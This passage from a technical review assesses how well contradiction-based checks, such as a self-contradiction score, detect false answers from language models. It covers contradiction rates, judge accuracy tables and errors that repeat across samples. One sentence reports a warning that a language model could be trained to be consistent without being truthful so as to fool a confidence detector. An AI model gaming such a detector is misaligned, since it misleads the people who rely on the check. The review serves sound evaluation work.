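Asking separate questions improved on support alone by only 0.031 and 0.017. Most of the gain came from the questions themselves. In a test on four of the models, about three quarters of the gain remained when the program did not pass suspicion on to later claims.

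The third row of the table tests the explanation that models invent details to fit what they have already written. If that is right, earlier claims should be more useful for the comparison than later ones. The reversed version, which uses later claims, kept a little under half of the gain and did worse than the standard version in 11 of 12 comparisons. But it also leaves out the claim itself, which the standard version compares with the new answers. Some of the loss may come from this omission, which weakens the result as evidence about order.

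For SRC, these results suggest that a contradiction check works better when the model wrote one of the two texts without seeing the other. Both halves of a split answer come from the same run of text and can share a false premise. But Fan and colleagues did not test splitting, and they compared against support from other answers, which already requires sampling. The results therefore don't show how much SRC would miss, or whether it would add anything to IUQ.

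Pedapati and colleagues suggested a similar feature for future work. A program would ask the model a related question twice, once alone and once with the original question and answer, and check whether the response changed.

The improvement also requires more computation. Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses 47% more tokens than an earlier method that links claims to the answers supporting them. That comparison includes the tokens GPT-4o used to mark the claims for the experiment, which an ordinary user would not need. Without them, the increase is about 80%.

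### How often models contradict themselves

Language models contradict themselves, but the best-known figures for how often this happens do not measure what SRC looks for. In 2023, Mündler and colleagues had four models write 360 descriptions of people and things. They found contradictions for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama 2 70B's and 22.9% of those by Vicuna 13B, a smaller open model.

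To find contradictions, a program went through each description sentence by sentence. It extracted a fact from the sentence, left part of it blank, and had the model write another sentence for the same place in the text. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. When given the start of the description and the words "He; was born", it wrote that he was born in 1960. Both sentences were false, since Wikipedia gives his birth year as 1957.

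A reader of the finished description would see only the first date, and SRC would have nothing to compare it with. These percentages therefore come closer to measuring contradiction between separate samples. Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different places in a text to future work and point out that a model can consistently repeat a false statement.

A language model checked for the contradictions. It received the two sentences and the text before them, explained its reasoning and then answered yes or no. In descriptions written by ChatGPT, ChatGPT itself found 83% of the contradictions, and 84% of those it reported were real. GPT-4 found 82%, with 91% of its reports correct, while Vicuna found only 25%. These models are long out of date, but the method shows that contradictions can be checked with their context intact, which SRC's random splits don't preserve. However,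 checking a description took 79 times as many tokens as writing it.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) counted consistency errors in finished long stories by various language models and found that the number rose roughly in proportion to length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.97 for DeepSeek V3.2. About 90% of Claude's stories were longer than 6,000 words, so a model's tendency to fit new text to earlier text does not keep it consistent at that length.

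A contradiction in a story also doesn't make a factual claim false, and most answers to questions are much shorter than stories. If contradictions are most common in very long texts, SRC is hardest to use where it could detect the most, because the text may not fit into the NLI model.

### Finding contradictions in documents and reasoning

Even when a text contradicts itself, current judges often miss it. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model. Decision models choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text.

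One test used ContraDoc, a set of 891 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, about half of which contain a deliberately inserted contradiction. The other used ROSCOE, which has 755 pieces of step-by-step reasoning, 89 of them labeled as contradictory. Each judge read the whole text. In the table, "missed" is the share of contradictory texts that a judge passed as consistent, and "false alarms" is the share of the other texts that it flagged.

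| Judge | ContraDoc, missed | ContraDoc, false alarms | ROSCOE, missed | ROSCOE, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 49% | 14% | 81% | 4% |
| d1 | 81% | 2% | 76% | 4% |
| Clef | 73% | 1% | 62% | 9% |
| Perplexity Decider | 45% | 5% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56% | 8% | 70% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31% | 13% | 63% | 7% |

GPT-6 Sol had the highest balanced accuracy on ContraDoc, at 77.7%, followed by Perplexity Decider at 75.0%. On ROSCOE, Perplexity Decider was slightly ahead of GPT-6 Sol, at 67.2% to 65.2%. All six judges did little better than guessing on the ROSCOE reasoning that did not involve arithmetic. The ROSCOE labels also cover some incoherent reasoning, so not every error the judges missed was a contradiction.

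Perplexity Decider found 91% of the contradictions made by inserting a new sentence but only 32% of those made by replacing an existing one. After an insertion, the contradicted statement is often still in the text, whereas a replacement may conflict only with something the rest of the text implies. Contradictions that models produce on their own could resemble either kind.

Ordinary answers probably contradict themselves much less often than the documents in ContraDoc, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If 50 of 1,000 answers contradicted themselves and the error rates were the same as on ContraDoc, Perplexity Decider would find about 28 and raise 48 false alarms, so 37% of its warnings would be right. GPT-6 Sol would find about 35 and raise 124 false alarms, so 22% of its warnings would be right.

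The decision models were also overconfident on these two datasets, where their confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 0.13 across models. Combining several decision models worked well for factual errors, but on contradictions no combination did better than Perplexity Decider alone.

Liu and colleagues did not test SRC or a small NLI model, but their results suggest that a low SRC score would often be uninformative for a second reason. Besides the false answers that contain no contradiction, there are probably others whose contradictions the NLI model fails to detect.

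### Errors that every sample repeats

Comparing separate answers, as SelfCheckGPT does, avoids some of these problems but fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error, defined as a case where the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same thing as the first.

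One study counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. In these errors, a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

The table shows how well semantic entropy separated correct answers from each kind of error. The figures are AUROCs.

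| Language model | SciQ, repeated errors | SciQ, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low figures follow largely from the definition. If all 15 samples agree, semantic entropy will be close to its minimum, so no correct answer can look much more certain. Correct answers that vary a little will look less certain than the errors, and the AUROC can then fall below 0.5. The more important finding is that these errors do not become rarer as models get larger.

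False answers that contain no contradiction limit what any signal based on contradiction can achieve. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and of its 40 errors, 25 vary between samples and 15 repeat. Even if a method ranks all 25 varying errors below every correct answer, the 15 repeated errors will at best tie with the correct answers, so the AUROC cannot exceed 25/40 + 0.5 × 15/40, or 0.81. Now suppose a better model gets 80 right, with 5 varying errors and 15 repeated ones. The limit falls to 0.63.

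SRC has much the same weakness, because a false statement that the model makes every time is also likely to be consistent with the rest of its answer.

Other studies suggest that repeated errors are common. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one class of confident errors by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten new samples. Among answers that a model gave with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of just 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen 8B. A measure based on the models' full range of next-word probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but a user with black-box access can't calculate it.

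Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three models each question six times. On TriviaQA, the models were right all six times on about 66% of the questions and never right on about 30%. On Natural Questions, the shares were about 32% and 63%. Only 3% to 5% of the questions had a mixture of right and wrong answers, so asking again rarely turned a wrong answer into the right one. These figures do not measure how often a model repeated the same error, because a model that is never right may still give six different wrong answers.

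Rewording a prompt can expose errors that repeating it does not. In the original test, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox. Depending on the model and type of prompt, models gave wrong answers under a new prompt to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six. Between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

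Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied prompts in a similar way and found more than 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical knowledge. They conclude that hallucination detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". Other features in the confidence model by Pedapati and colleagues do use altered prompts, so it could catch some errors that recur when the same prompt is repeated. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing the meanings of answers to detect errors that rewording the prompt can correct, and examining the model's internal states to detect errors that no rewording corrects.

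A second language model may also help, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the internal states of a second model as it read the question and answer. In detecting repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, a classifier that used only Llama 3.1 70B's internal states had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one that used Qwen's own. This approach needs only black-box access to the model that wrote the answer, but it requires full access to the second model and training answers marked as correct or incorrect.

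Making a model more consistent will not necessarily make it more truthful. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) proposes ways to repair inconsistent answers about relations in time and space, but reports no effective method yet for keeping the repaired answers in line with reality. Pedapati and colleagues warn that someone who knows which features a confidence model uses could exploit them, for example by training a language model to be consistent without being truthful.

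### True answers that look contradictory

The opposite error occurs when a correct answer contains statements that seem to conflict. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | Why it can be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reported disagreement | One biographer gives her birth year as 1890. Another gives 1892. | Each sentence reports a source. |
| Correction | The total is 40. That leaves out the children, so the total is 45. | The second sentence withdraws the first. |
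| Hypothetical | If the bridge had closed, the town would have no road. The town has two roads. | The first sentence describes something that did not happen. |
| Change over time | The museum charged for entry in 1990. Entry is free. | The sentences describe different times. |
| Different ways of counting | The PlayStation 4 is an eighth-generation console. It is the fourth PlayStation. | One count covers the whole industry, the other a single brand. |

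An NLI model may handle these pairs well when it receives both sentences in order with nothing between them. But a random split can separate them from an explanation such as "Two biographers disagree".

Even a perfect NLI model would sometimes give a misleading result. A common proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction starts by assuming that it is one, written in lowest terms. It then shows that the top and bottom numbers are both even, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms. The proof depends on this contradiction, so an SRC score close to 1 would describe the text accurately but would not be evidence against the answer.

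False alarms of this kind may be most common in careful answers. Suppose a museum opened in 1950, but one guidebook gives 1960. An answer that gives the correct date and mentions the guidebook's mistake contains two dates, which an NLI model could treat as a conflict. An answer that gives only 1960 has no second date to conflict with, so SRC could rate the correct answer as more suspect than the false one.

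A stricter check could follow the annotation rules in *Beyond Correctness*, which require an annotator to point to the two conflicting passages. The passages must use the same measurement convention, so "10 miles" and "16 kilometres" do not conflict. An answer does contradict itself if it identifies an object as a bronze *zun*, a type of Chinese vessel, and ends by calling it a bronze *ding*, a different type. So does an answer that explains why option A is correct and option B breaks the conditions, and then chooses B.

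The rules apply only to the final answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and may try an idea and then reject it. A program should remove this reasoning before it calculates SRC, or it will count rejected ideas as contradictions.

To apply the other rules, a program needs more than a contradiction probability, because it has to find the two passages and read the text around them. A language model could do this for the few answers with a high SRC score, using one additional call for each. It would still have to recognise quotations, corrections and assumptions, and the results on ContraDoc suggest that it would also dismiss some real contradictions.
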